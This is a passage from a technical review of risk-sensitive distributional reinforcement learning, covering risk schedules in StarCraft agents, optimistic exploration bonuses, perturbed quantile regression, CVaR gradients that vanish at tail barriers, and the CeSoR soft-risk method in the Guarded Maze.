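The fixed agents were weak. Sun and colleagues reported a median win rate of 95% for ordinary DMIX on MMM2 after the same 8 million steps, compared with the 4% average here. They also reported 91% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 90% on corridor and 49% on 6h_vs_8z, all higher than the scheduled agents' win rates. Sun and colleagues tuned the network size for each map, while Oh, Kim and Yun ran five battles in parallel, which may have meant fewer network updates for the same number of steps. The schedule may therefore have made up for a weakness in this set-up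 that better tuning would also have removed.

The averse agents' target concerns the worst quarter of returns, which neither paper measured, so win rates can't show whether the agents became more cautious in that sense. The reward also counts damage and kills, so a higher return doesn't always mean more wins. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, Sun and colleagues found that an older algorithm, QMIX, had an average return of 20.2 and won 67% of battles, while another, VDN, had an average return of 19.8 and won 89%.

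### A schedule hidden by random actions

Even the longest of these schedules takes up only 0.6% of training, and on MMM2 both targets used the shortest, which lasts 10,000 steps. The probability of a random action, ε, falls from 1 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 steps and is still 0.81 when the MMM2 schedule ends. Each agent has therefore used its risk-based ranking in only about 950 of the 10,000 steps. With an averse target, the range is risk-seeking for only the first half of the schedule, which includes roughly 240 of those choices. It is hard to see how so few actions could raise the win rate from near zero to 61% almost 8 million steps later.

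The agents also have little basis for optimism early in training. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) point out in *Tackling Uncertainties in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Integration of Agent Termination Dynamics* that predicted return distributions are prone to error before the agents have explored much. Their StarCraft method has no risk schedule and adds a training penalty based on how many units die.

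The schedule might instead affect the learning target. In the 2023 pseudocode, the levels in the loss also come from the moving range, much as in Lyu and Amato's printed loss. Early updates would then inflate the learned returns, and the effect could outlast the schedule. A risk-averse schedule would later lower the returns. The 2022 paper describes the range only as a rule for choosing actions. The range starts at 0.75 to 1 in the 2022 paper and at 0.99 to 1 in the 2023 paper. It is therefore unclear from the published win rates which change to the agent produced the gain.

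### Longer schedules and harder tasks

The finding that longer schedules did worse comes from 3s5z, an easy map. Oh, Kim and Yun blamed the agents' exploring for too long. Oh and colleagues later tried schedules of 100,000 to 1 million steps with DRIMA, an algorithm that has separate risk settings for teammates' behaviour and for the environment. Longer schedules again did worse on 3s5z but did better on MMM2 and 6h_vs_8z.

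The DRIMA runs are better evidence for risk-seeking as exploration, because the schedules last well beyond the random phase. On MMM2, with 1 million steps, scheduling raised the win rate from 5.5% to 54.4% for an averse target and from 20.7% to 30.3% for a neutral one. The follow-up also compared the schedule with ε-greedy exploration on super-hard maps, after searching decay lengths of up to 1 million steps for both, and the schedule did best. Searching decay lengths for both matters because a hard map may just need more exploration of any kind. On 6h_vs_8z, *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) decays ε over 1 million steps, twenty times as long as in the DMIX runs.

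Oh and colleagues also bound how far learning can lag behind a moving range:

$$d(Z_t, Z^*_t) \le \gamma^t d(Z_0, Z^*_1) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\gamma^{t-i}\, d(Z^*_i, Z^*_{i+1})$$

Z*ᵢ is the distribution that learning would settle on if the range stayed at its i-th setting, and d is the largest gap between two quantile functions. Each change in the range adds an error that is multiplied by γ with every update. At γ = 0.99, 37% of that error remains after 100 updates and less than 1% after 500. The bound assumes exact updates in every state, so an agent learning from samples will lag further behind.

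### Why optimism can help a team

Fixed risk-seeking gave little help to the single agents in the Atari comparison, but it could help teams, because much of the variation in an agent's returns comes from teammates who are still learning and can disappear once they learn to cooperate.

Oh and colleagues tested this in a hunting game in which two predators earn 10 for catching prey together and a predator that catches prey alone loses 2. If a partner joins in one time in ten, the average reward for trying is −0.8, so a risk-neutral predator does better to stay away. The best quarter of outcomes averages 2.8, so a risk-seeking predator keeps trying. Once partners join in more than one time in six, the average reward is positive, and the agents can return to risk-neutral play and still keep hunting. A risk-averse predator that judges by the average of the worst quarter of outcomes needs a partner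 who joins in about 79% of the time. Switching to a risk-averse target before cooperation is that reliable would make the predators stop hunting together.

Predators with a fixed, neutral risk level learned to avoid the penalty but not to hunt together. Those whose risk level followed a schedule lost reward at first, then learned to cooperate. The schedules lasted 100,000 or 500,000 of the 800,000 training steps, long enough to affect what the agents experienced. Each curve averages only three runs. The follow-up also tests a schedule from risk-seeking to neutral on two single-player Atari games where rewards are hard to find. It reports strong early exploration in Venture but concludes that Montezuma's Revenge needs an extra reward for exploring.

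Later work has developed the case for optimism in teams without using a timed schedule. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives an objective that evaluates a policy as if the team could shift towards better joint actions, with a penalty that grows with the size of the shift. A parameter sets how optimistic the evaluation is, and setting it to zero gives ordinary risk-neutral learning. A schedule could lower this parameter over time, but the derivation keeps it constant.

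In *The Price of Paranoia*, Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) propose changing a risk parameter in response to results. They study a game in which cooperating gives a reward of 5 if the partner also cooperates and −5 if not, while the safe action always gives 2. Cooperating has the higher average reward when the partner cooperates more than 70% of the time, and they show with an approximation that risk aversion about returns raises this threshold. Their rule therefore shrinks the learning updates for cooperative actions when the partner is unpredictable, and leaves the returns unchanged. It shrinks the updates more after rewards fall and less as rewards recover.

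Ganguly and colleagues hold the parameter at 1 or −1 in their main experiments, so those experiments don't test the adaptive rule. They also label the value 1 inconsistently. They call it risk-seeking in the main runs, where it produces stable cooperation, but risk-averse in a separate test with a noisier partner, where cooperation falls to about 50%.

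## Optimistic exploration that fades as data accumulate

The StarCraft schedule of Oh, Kim and Yun lowered the agents' optimism linearly over a number of steps the designer chose. Three other methods take the rate of decline from theory. Mavrin and colleagues base it on how fast quantile estimates improve with data, and Keramati and colleagues base it on how often the agent has tried each action. *Pitfall of Optimism* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2023) randomises the agent's risk preference and shrinks the randomness fast enough for learning to converge. Each method keeps its target fixed throughout training. The target is CVaR for Keramati's agent and the average return for Mavrin's and Cho's.

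### A bonus from the upper half of the distribution

Mavrin and colleagues start from QR-DQN, a predecessor of IQN that learns the return at N fixed quantile levels, θ₁ to θ_N. Their agent picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c_t\,\sigma_+(s,a), \qquad \sigma_+^2 = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=N/2}^{N}\left(\theta_{N/2}-\theta_i\right)^2, \qquad c_t = 50\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{t}}$$

Q is the average return and t is the training step. The bonus σ₊ measures how far the upper half of the returns spreads above the median. The lower half is left out because a long tail of bad outcomes is no reason for optimism. The factor c_t falls at the same rate that Mavrin and colleagues give for the uncertainty due to limited data in quantile regression. The factor is about 1.5 after 10,000 steps, 0.19 after a million and 0.06 after ten million.

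Action B from the earlier example (10 with probability 0.8, otherwise 0) gets no bonus once the agent has learned its distribution, because its median is already 10. A bonus based on the full standard deviation would add 4. But an action C that pays 25 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing has an average of 5, a median of 0 and a σ₊ of 7.9. An agent that knows both distributions perfectly still prefers C to action A, which always pays 6, until c_t falls to 0.126, which takes about 2.3 million steps.

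Mavrin and colleagues compared an upper-half bonus with a full-variance bonus on slot machines with lopsided payouts and found a significant advantage for the upper-half bonus. But the set-up printed in their paper should have produced the opposite result, because the best machine's payouts have a long lower tail and the other machines' have a long upper tail. With accurate estimates, the upper-half bonus would be almost six times as large for the inferior machines as for the best one, while the full-variance bonus would be equal for all of them. The paper may have swapped the two formulas.

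The main test covered 49 Atari games, with three runs of 40 million frames (10 million agent steps) per game. The agent took no random actions, so all exploration came from the bonus, whereas random actions hid most of the short StarCraft schedules. The agent's cumulative reward was on average 483% higher than that of QR-DQN with ε-greedy exploration, and it did better in 12 of 14 hard games. That average includes what Mavrin and colleagues call a big win in Venture. When the baseline scores close to zero, even a modest score is a very large percentage gain, so a few games could account for most of the 483%. The median score relative to human players also rose, which is better evidence of a general improvement.

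Performance on the game Venture fell sharply when c_t was held constant instead of decaying. In the CARLA driving simulator, where the agent lost a point for each infraction and gained a little for progress, an agent with the decaying bonus reached near-optimal reward in half the time QR-DQN needed.

### When the bonus rewards noise

Cho and colleagues argue that an agent that always adds the bonus favours actions with random outcomes, even if the bonus decays, because the learned return distribution reflects the environment's randomness as well as the agent's ignorance. They call this a "one-sided tendency on risk" and say it degrades the data the agent collects.

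The test of this criticism used a row of five states. The agent starts in the middle and can move left, move right or choose one of four actions that do nothing. The left end gives a reward of about 10. The right end gives about 5 or about 13 with equal probability, so its average is 9. An agent with the upper-half bonus learned the right end's distribution correctly but went left too rarely to learn that the left end was better. Across ten runs, it kept choosing worse actions even when it had started with the best ones.

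Cho and colleagues then changed only the sign and size of the bonus, multiplying it at each step by a random draw from a standard normal distribution, so that it became a penalty half the time. This agent found the better route, which is good evidence that constant optimism was the cause.

Their account of the timing is less convincing. They report that the agent began to try other actions at around 20,000 steps, after the decay had already made its choices close to pure exploitation. But the formula suggests that the bonus was still large. The right end's median is the lower payout, so σ₊ is 4, and c_t at 20,000 steps is 1.1. The bonus is then about 4.4, while the two averages differ by only 1. Even with perfect estimates, the agent would prefer the right end for about 527,000 steps, so it probably stayed there because of too much optimism rather than too little.

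The length of the detour also depends heavily on the constant in front of the decay. Cho and colleagues used 50, the value from the Atari experiments. With a constant of 1, the same calculation gives 67 steps. They also varied the constant between 1 and 5,000 and report that the bonus is hard to balance against the returns. Even so, the criticism is that the bias lasts too long at a given setting, since c_t eventually falls low enough for the agent to choose the action with the better average.

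Atari games are largely deterministic, so the good results on them don't refute the charge that the bonus leads the agent to chase noise. The 55-game comparison by Cho and colleagues doesn't confirm the charge either, because its table doesn't include the upper-half bonus. *Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports better exploration on three Atari games when the bonus uses a more accurate variance estimate. Its method also makes the learned quantiles more accurate, so the better scores may have come from better estimates of the average return.

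A bonus can avoid the problem by measuring epistemic uncertainty separately. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) keeps a probability distribution over the unknown transition probabilities. It averages the value of the next state under each candidate set of probabilities, then takes a high quantile of these averages. Averaging removes the environment's randomness, so the bonus reflects only uncertainty about the probabilities. This requires the agent to have a model of the environment and a measure of its uncertainty about that model. Cho and colleagues consider such estimates hard to obtain with deep networks and look for a method that doesn't need them.

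### Random preferences instead of constant optimism

Their remedy, perturbed quantile regression (PQR), gives the agent a new risk preference at every decision. One draw may emphasise bad outcomes and the next good ones. The draws come from what Cho and colleagues call an ambiguity set, which contains every reweighting of the quantile levels that moves the average return by no more than a limit Δ. As Δ shrinks, the agent's preferences close in on risk-neutral. In practice it works as follows:

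1. The agent draws N random shares x₁ to x_N that add up to 1, from a distribution that gives most of the total to a small part of the levels.
2. It gives level i the weight 1 + Δₜ(Nxᵢ − 1), replaces negative weights with zero and rescales the rest.
3. It picks the action whose returns have the highest weighted average.
4. The same kind of choice selects the next action inside the learning target, but the target uses that action's return distribution without any reweighting.

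Once Δₜ is below 1, each action's score is simply a mixture:

$$(1-\Delta_t)\times \text{average return} \;+\; \Delta_t \times \text{randomly weighted average}$$

In the row of five states, a draw that puts nearly all its weight on one level favours the right end half the time and the left end otherwise, whereas the upper-half bonus would favour the right end every time. A random draw can raise the right end's weighted average to at most 13. This can outweigh the left end's 10 only if Δₜ is above 0.25, so below that the agent always goes left once its estimates are accurate.

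However, PQR is not indifferent between actions with equal averages. A gamble that usually pays slightly more than a certain alternative, but occasionally much less, will win most of the draws that rest on a single quantile level. PQR's random preferences are balanced across quantile levels, but this does not guarantee that it chooses each action equally often.

In the row of five states, PQR estimated the return distributions more accurately than either version of the upper-half bonus. Cho and colleagues also ran PQR on 55 Atari games for 50 million frames, with five runs per game. The table gives scores as percentages of a human baseline. "Sticky" means the game repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, which adds noise. Rainbow combines several improvements to the deep Q-network.

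| Agent | Mean, standard | Median, standard | Mean, sticky | Median, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 559% | 118% | 562% | 93% |
| PQR | 1121% | 124% | 962% | 123% |
| IQN | 902% | 131% | 940% | 124% |
| Rainbow | 1160% | 154% | 965% | 123% |

PQR doubled QR-DQN's mean score in the standard result. The difference was 562 percentage points, not the 562% gain that Cho and colleagues describe. The median rose by only 6 points, so a small number of games probably produced most of the gain. With sticky actions the median rose by 30 points, which is consistent with random preferences working well under noise. PQR beat QR-DQN on 39 games and IQN on 34. QR-DQN and IQN explore with random actions, so the comparison shows that random preferences can explore better than random actions, but it doesn't test whether they explore better than optimism.

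*Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* applies the method to IQN as PAIQN and adds ordinary random actions. The simulated tasks are steering a boat through currents and obstacles and flying a small drone indoors. Choosing actions risk-neutrally at test time, PAIQN succeeded in 82.7% of the hardest boat layouts, versus 73.3% for ordinary IQN. Indoors it succeeded in 84.0%, versus 70.2% for IQN at its best fixed risk level. The indoor IQN drew a new CVaR level for each training episode, so part of that gap may come from how IQN was trained. The boat comparison is fairer because its IQN trained risk-neutrally throughout, but the spread between sets of layouts is as large as 9 points.

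PAIQN has the same difficulty with random actions as the StarCraft schedule. Δ starts at 5,000 and falls almost exactly in proportion to 1/t, so it drops below 1 after about 5,000 steps and below 0.25 after about 20,000. In the boat task, the probability of a random action falls from 1 to 0.05 over the first tenth of training. If training lasts a million steps, it is still 0.95 when Δ drops below 1 and 0.81 when Δ drops below 0.25. The agent would then act at random in most of the steps where its preferences are strongly distorted. It would still use those preferences to select the next action in the learning target, which may be how they affect the result.

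### Optimism about a cautious target

The agents above are trained to maximize average return and use the upper tail only to explore. Keramati and colleagues instead want to learn a policy with a high CVaR from little data. Their agent makes the estimated return distribution optimistic, then computes CVaR from it.

The optimistic distribution takes a small probability away from the worst outcomes and gives it to the highest return the designer considers possible, V_max. If n is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, the cumulative probability becomes

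$$F_{\text{opt}}(x) = \max\left(F(x) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}},\, 0\right) \quad \text{for } x < V_{\max}$$

The probability moved is c/√n, where c is constant, so it falls as the number of visits, n, grows. In the table's example, c = 0.5, and an action returns 0 with probability 0.1 and 10, the highest possible return, with probability 0.9.

| Visits n | Probability moved | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Average return |
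|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 9.5 |
| 2,500 | 0.01 | 1 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 9.05 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0 | 9 |

After 100 visits, the optimistic shift moves half of the worst tenth of outcomes from 0 to 10, so the worst tenth of the new distribution is half zeros and half tens. This raises the average by 0.5 and CVaR by 5, because CVaR divides the change by α, which is 0.1 here. Optimism therefore takes much longer to fade when the target is cautious. The excess falls to 0.5 after 100 visits for the average and after 10,000 for CVaR.

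A formula shows why this optimism acts like a risk schedule. Writing ε for c/√n, the CVaR of the optimistic distribution is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{\varepsilon}^{\alpha+\varepsilon} F^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

where any level above 1 counts as V_max. The agent averages the original returns over a window of width α that begins at ε and slides down to the target window as ε shrinks. In the StarCraft schedule, a single timer moved the range for every action at once. Here each action has its own window, which moves only when the agent tries that action, so an action that the agent discovers late still gets its full share of optimism.

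Keramati and colleagues also use the optimistic distribution in the learning target, whereas the methods of Mavrin and Cho don't use their distortions there. Optimism about a distant state can then affect the decisions that lead to it. The shifts add up along a chain of deterministic moves. If the agent has visited each of 25 states 100 times, the shift is 0.05 per state and 1.25 in total, so from the start, the end of the chain appears to offer the highest possible return.

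The first test is a chain of 25 states, at each of which the agent decides whether to replace an ageing machine. Replacement ends the episode and costs about 22 at the beginning of the chain but only 10 at the end. Waiting costs almost nothing until the last state, where keeping the machine costs 8 on average with a standard deviation of 10. Never replacing the machine therefore gives the lowest average cost. In the worst quarter of cases, however, keeping it to the end costs about 20.7, compared with 10.4 for replacing it in the last state. At α = 0.25, the agent should therefore wait until the last state and then replace the machine.

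Random exploration rarely gets far enough to discover this. Even an agent that already prefers to wait reaches the last state in only 29% of episodes when 10% of its actions are random. At the baseline's initial rate of 90%, it almost never gets there. The optimistic agent quickly reached the optimal CVaR, while the ε-greedy agents learned more slowly. The advantage was similar at α = 0.1 and α = 0.5.

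In a simulated HIV treatment task, the agent chooses among four drug combinations every 20 days for 1,000 days, with some noise in how well the drugs work. In a third simulator, which models type 1 diabetes, the agent chooses among six insulin doses at each decision, and the dose may vary randomly and take effect late. Both tasks have continuous states that never repeat exactly, so counting visits is useless. The agent instead trains a density model on the states and actions it has seen and derives a pseudo-count from how much one more observation would change the model. The formula also contains a factor that makes all pseudo-counts grow with time, so optimism in these tasks fades partly because time passes.

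The optimistic agent learned a better CVaR at α = 0.25 on the HIV task than ε-greedy exploration or IQN did. The diabetes result is more persuasive, because Keramati and colleagues tuned all methods on one virtual patient and tested them on three others. They also counted the training episodes with dangerously high or low blood sugar:

| Virtual patient | ε-greedy | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% ± 3.6 | 4.2% ± 2.3 |
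| Adult 4 | 2.3% ± 0.3 | 1.4% ± 0.6 |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% ± 0.3 | 1.7% ± 0.6 |

Optimism therefore didn't make training more dangerous here. The ε-greedy agent starts by choosing nine in ten doses at random, so some of its bad episodes come from random doses. Keramati and colleagues attribute their lower rates to learning a safe policy faster, and don't claim that their method explores safely. They recommend it only where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic. They tuned both methods on the diabetes task, trying ten ε schedules and seven values of c. But they didn't test a version that slides the window on a timer, which would show how much the visit counts contribute.

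Cho and colleagues cite this method, alongside the upper-half bonus, as measuring uncertainty by the variance of the learned quantiles. It actually uses the visit count. Their criticism still partly applies, because at equal visit counts a gamble gets more optimism than an action with a certain return. Sliding the window can make a large difference for the gamble, but it makes none for the certain return until the window extends above level 1.

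The bias ends much sooner than with the upper-half bonus, because the optimism about the gamble shrinks each time the agent chooses it. In the table's example, the agent would prefer the gamble to a certain return of 3 for the gamble's first 277 tries, then never choose it again. In a single choice between the two ends of Cho's row of states, with α = 0.25 and c = 2 (the largest value tried on the machine task), the agent would prefer the right end to a known return of 10 for only the first 24 tries. Giving noisy actions more optimism at first also makes sense, because estimating the lower tail of a noisy return takes more data.

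### What the agents converge to

Cho and colleagues prove that PQR converges to the best risk-neutral policy's average returns if the limits Δ₁, Δ₂, … have a finite sum and the weights stay bounded. A limit that falls as 1/t doesn't qualify, because its sum grows without end. They therefore use

$$\Delta_t = \Delta_0\, t^{-1.001}$$

whose sum is finite but about 1,000 times Δ₀. After ten million steps, this schedule is still within 2% of 1/t, which breaks the condition. No experiment of ordinary length could tell the two apart, so the condition offers little guidance on how fast to shrink Δ.

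A finite sum is also more than convergence requires. For its version of the weights, *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* proves that, once Δₜ is at most 1, each exact update satisfies

$$\|Q_{t+1}-Q^*\| \le \gamma\|Q_t-Q^*\| + \frac{\gamma D}{K} + 2\gamma D\Delta_t$$

Here Q* is the best attainable average return, D is the width of the range of possible returns, K is the number of quantile levels, and the double bars mean the largest error over all states and actions. Because γ shrinks old errors at every update, the effect of the random preferences fades away as long as Δₜ approaches zero, however slowly. The term with K does not shrink with further updates, and with γ = 0.99 it allows a final error larger than D unless K is at least 100. The bound is therefore much more useful for understanding how the effect of the random preferences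 fades than for judging the accuracy of the final values.

With exact updates, the method of Mavrin and colleagues also converges to the risk-neutral optimum, by the same reasoning. The factor c_t in its upper-half bonus has an infinite sum, so it would fail the condition of Cho and colleagues. But σ₊ is at most D/2, so choosing the wrong next action causes an error of at most c_t D/2, which goes to zero.

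None of this settles the dispute about noise, because the proofs assume that every update reaches all states and actions, and the objection is that a biased agent neglects some of them. An agent that stops going left in the row of five states gets no more data to correct its estimate, regardless of the bound.

Because these agents end up choosing actions by their average return, any caution has to be added later. Mavrin and colleagues trained a driving agent with the bonus, then had it choose actions by the 0.1-quantile of return instead of the average. Over 1,000 test episodes, it entered the opposite lane once every 4.55 km instead of every 1.35 km and hit a pedestrian once every 52 km instead of every 16 km. It hit other cars about twice as often, though with half the impact.

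PAIQN becomes cautious at deployment by scoring each action under the worst reweighting within a set distance of equal weights. The distances used are so small that the score is only about 0.1 standard deviations below the average return in the boat task and 0.014 below it indoors. The agent therefore stays almost risk-neutral, and its success rate rises by 4 points on the hardest boat layouts and 0.3 points indoors. With CVaR at α = 0.25, the same trained network succeeds in fewer than 11% of boat layouts at every difficulty, so varied preferences early in training had not prepared it for a strongly risk-averse setting.

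Of the three agents, only Keramati's is trained toward a risk-averse target, and it has the weakest guarantees. For a fixed policy and fixed data, Keramati and colleagues prove that learning with the shifted distributions converges. They also prove that, if c is large enough, the resulting CVaR is very probably no lower than the true one at every risk level simultaneously. The second result rests on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a sampled cumulative distribution can differ from the true one. For a single reward distribution and 95% confidence, the inequality requires a c of about 1.36. The best values in the medical tasks were 0.5 and 0.8, which give less optimism than the proof requires.

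There is no such proof for an agent that improves its policy as it learns. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) shows that updates which always pick the next action with the best risk measure may fail to converge or to find the best policy for the whole episode. In its three-state example, the action that looks best from the second state onwards is the wrong one for the whole episode. The best choice can depend on the rewards already collected. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge this and look for a good policy that ignores past rewards. Their agent reached the optimum in the machine task, where the optimum could be computed exactly, but it is not guaranteed to do so elsewhere.

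Liang and Luo (2022), in *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds*, obtain a guarantee for optimistic learning by changing the risk measure. They use the entropic risk measure,

$$U_\beta(Z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta Z}\right]$$

which for small β is close to the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so a negative β makes the agent risk-averse. With this measure, a policy that is best for the whole episode is also best from every later point, and the agent can safely work backwards one step at a time. The total shortfall from the best policy then grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall goes to zero. But the bound also grows exponentially with the strength of the risk preference times the length of the episode, so it is of little use for a very cautious agent with a long task.

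Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, stay closer to a tail target. Their agent is optimistic about the transition probabilities, within limits set by the data, and plans for an average of the quantiles just below a chosen level. They average because a single quantile can jump when the estimated probabilities change slightly. They also prove that computing either the single quantile or the average exactly is PP-hard, even for a fixed policy in an environment with two states and one action, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

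## Starting risk-neutral and tightening the level in a maze and a driving game

Optimistic exploration can't fix blindness to success, because the objective still discards the good episodes. Greenberg and colleagues therefore change the objective with CeSoR (cross-entropy soft risk), an algorithm that starts by maximising the average return and gradually lowers the risk level to the target. During this schedule, it trains the agent under harder conditions than the agent will meet in use. In a maze, the agent needed both the schedule and the harder conditions to succeed. With the schedule alone, it learned a risk-neutral policy and kept it after the risk level reached the target.

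### How the plain method fails in the maze

The Guarded Maze has a short path to the goal, through a zone where a guard may demand a payment, and a long path around that zone. The agent loses one point per step. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) reuse the maze in *Return Capping*, with a guard who is present 20% of the time and takes a random payment, exponentially distributed with a mean of 32. Payments on the short path therefore average 6.4 points. The long path's extra steps lose more points than that, so a risk-neutral agent should take the short path. At the target risk level of 0.05, the long path is far better, because payments in the worst 5% of short-path episodes average 32 × (1 + ln 4), or about 76.

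The CVaR policy gradient of Tamar and colleagues learns neither path. It uses only the worst episodes, weighting each by R − q, the gap between its return and the threshold. At first the agent moves almost at random, and its worst episodes are those in which it meets the guard, so the updates teach it to avoid the guard's zone. In the original maze the step penalty stops after 32 steps, so an agent that never reaches the target scores −32. That is better than the −73 that a risk-neutral agent scored at this risk level, so the agent learns to stay where it is. An episode that happens to follow the long path scores better still, so it falls outside the worst 5% and the optimiser never uses it. The conference slides for *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) use this maze to illustrate blindness to success.

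Mead and colleagues found a similar failure in a betting game. The agent starts with 16 tokens, makes six bets and wins each with probability 0.8. If it bet an eighth of its tokens every time, it would gain about 1.2 tokens on average in the worst fifth of games. But at a risk level of 0.2, the plain method converged to betting nothing.

Blindness to success may not be the only cause. Mead and colleagues note that the plain method scores every action by the return of the whole episode, including rewards that came before the action, and doesn't estimate how good each state is. They built a stronger version on PPO, a common policy gradient method that limits how much one update can change the policy, but it still used only the worst fraction of episodes.

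Both versions had six runs each in the maze without the 32-step limit. No run of the plain method reached the target. With PPO, two runs learned the long path, one learned the short path and three never learned to reach the target. PPO's better credit for individual actions therefore helped, but only in some runs.

In a lunar-landing simulator, the PPO version learned to land on the safe side and then stopped improving. Mead and colleagues think blindness to success is the likely reason.

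### When the gradient is exactly zero

Ignoring successes slows learning, but learning can also stop completely. A policy has a tail barrier of size β if the lowest fraction β of its returns all have the same value. When β is larger than α, the threshold q equals that value. No episode then has a return below q, R − q is zero for episodes at q, and the method ignores episodes above q, so the whole update is zero.

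Suppose a quarter of the agent's episodes in the maze end at −32, while the other three quarters follow the long path and score about −4. The CVaR at α = 0.05 is −32, and the policy doesn't change, even though most episodes score much better. More data would not help, because the true gradient is also zero. If failures fell from 25% of episodes to 24%, the worst 5% would still all be failures. CVaR begins to rise only when fewer than 5% of episodes fail.

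Theorem 1 of Greenberg and colleagues concerns how long an agent stays in this position. If β is above α, the agent will very probably make no change to its policy, even over a long training run. The reason is that a batch of N episodes can produce an update only if fewer than αN of them fall in the barrier. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample share is likely to stray from its true probability, gives

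$$P(\text{any change in } M \text{ updates}) \le M e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, a batch contains 100 barrier episodes on average, and the policy changes only if the batch contains fewer than 20. The exponent is −2 × 400 × 0.2² = −32, so the probability that one batch changes the policy is at most 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Over a million updates, the probability of any change is at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, or about one in 80 million. The probabilities can be added because a policy that hasn't changed has the same probability of changing at the next update.

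This result requires a wide gap between β and α. With β = 0.06, a batch contains 24 barrier episodes on average, and about one batch in six has fewer than 20. The result also applies only to the CVaR gradient. Many agents add a bonus for varied behaviour, which can change the policy even when the CVaR gradient is zero.

Tamar and colleagues assume that returns are continuous, which rules out tail barriers. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, say that researchers often overlook the vanishing gradient because of this assumption. The gradient can vanish at the very start of training, and *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) describes this in a maze where the policy is still random and α is small.

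### The soft-risk schedule

CeSoR replaces the fixed level α with a level α′ that falls in a straight line:

$$\alpha' = \max\left(\alpha,\; 1-(1-\alpha)\frac{m}{\rho M}\right)$$

Here m is the number of the current update, M is the total number of updates and ρ is the share of training the schedule covers. The table uses α = 0.05, M = 250 and ρ = 0.8, with a batch of 400 episodes.

| Update | Level α′ | Episodes in the worst fraction | 1/α′ |
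|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.763 | 305 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.525 | 210 | 1.9 |
| 150 | 0.288 | 115 | 3.5 |
| 200 to 250 | 0.05 | 20 | 20 |

A tail barrier stops learning only when it is larger than the current risk level. In the example with 25% failures, CVaR at α′ = 0.525 is −17.3, and each percentage-point drop in the failure rate raises it by about 0.5, so the agent can learn from its successes again.

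This is possible only for a limited time, because the schedule lowers the level below 0.25 at about update 158 and below 0.1 at about update 190. An agent that still fails in 10% of its episodes by then meets the barrier again. The schedule works only if the agent reduces its failures at least as fast as α′ falls, but the formula doesn't take the agent's failure rate into account.

As with any linear schedule, most of the increase in caution comes near the end, with about half of the total rise in 1/α′ in the last ten updates before α′ reaches its target. The agent then has 50 updates at the target level to adapt its policy.

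### Sampling hard conditions instead of bad strategies

A low return can result from a bad strategy or from bad luck. CVaR is meant to protect the finished agent against bad luck, but early in training the worst episodes may mostly reflect bad strategies. Greenberg and colleagues want the agent to concentrate on hard conditions without learning only from low-return episodes. They use a sampler to make the conditions harder and a schedule that starts by training on episodes with all returns.

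The sampler uses the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a probability distribution to the samples that meet some criterion. The designer describes the conditions of an episode by a variable C, such as the guard's presence and the payment demanded. D_φ is a family of distributions over C, and φ₀ gives the original one. Each update has four parts:

1. The agent plays some episodes under the original conditions and the rest under conditions drawn from the current D_φ.
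2. Each episode that uses the sampler's conditions gets an importance weight w = D_φ₀(C) / D_φ(C), the ratio of the original probability to the new one. The other episodes get a weight of 1.
3. The sampler selects the episodes with the lowest returns and adjusts φ to make their conditions more likely, counting each episode by its weight.
4. The agent updates its policy on the weighted episodes.

With these weights and the schedule, the CVaR policy gradient becomes

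$$\frac{1}{\alpha' N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le q} w_i\,(R_i-q)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(i)$$

Suppose the sampler raises the probability that the guard is present from 0.2 to 0.8 and leaves the payments unchanged. An episode with the guard then has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and one without the guard has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the agent takes the short path in all 400 episodes, it meets the guard about 320 times instead of 80. The worst 5% of outcomes now correspond to about 80 episodes with a weight of 0.25 instead of 20 with a weight of 1. Their total weight is still 20, but the estimate uses four times as many examples and is less noisy.

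Tamar and colleagues had already used importance sampling to make CVaR gradients less noisy, which significantly improved their results. In CeSoR, the sampler also learns which conditions are hard for the current policy, so the designer doesn't have to choose them in advance.

### What the schedule and the sampler each contribute

Greenberg and colleagues trained four variants in the maze, with and without each part.

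| Schedule | Sampler | Result in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | never learns the long path |
| No | Yes | never learns the long path |
| Yes | No | learns the short path and keeps it at α′ = 0.05 |
| Yes | Yes | learns the long path |

The sampler alone fails because the agent encounters more guards while the objective still discards the successful episodes. The schedule alone also fails, which is more surprising because the agent spends much of its training on an objective that favours the long path.

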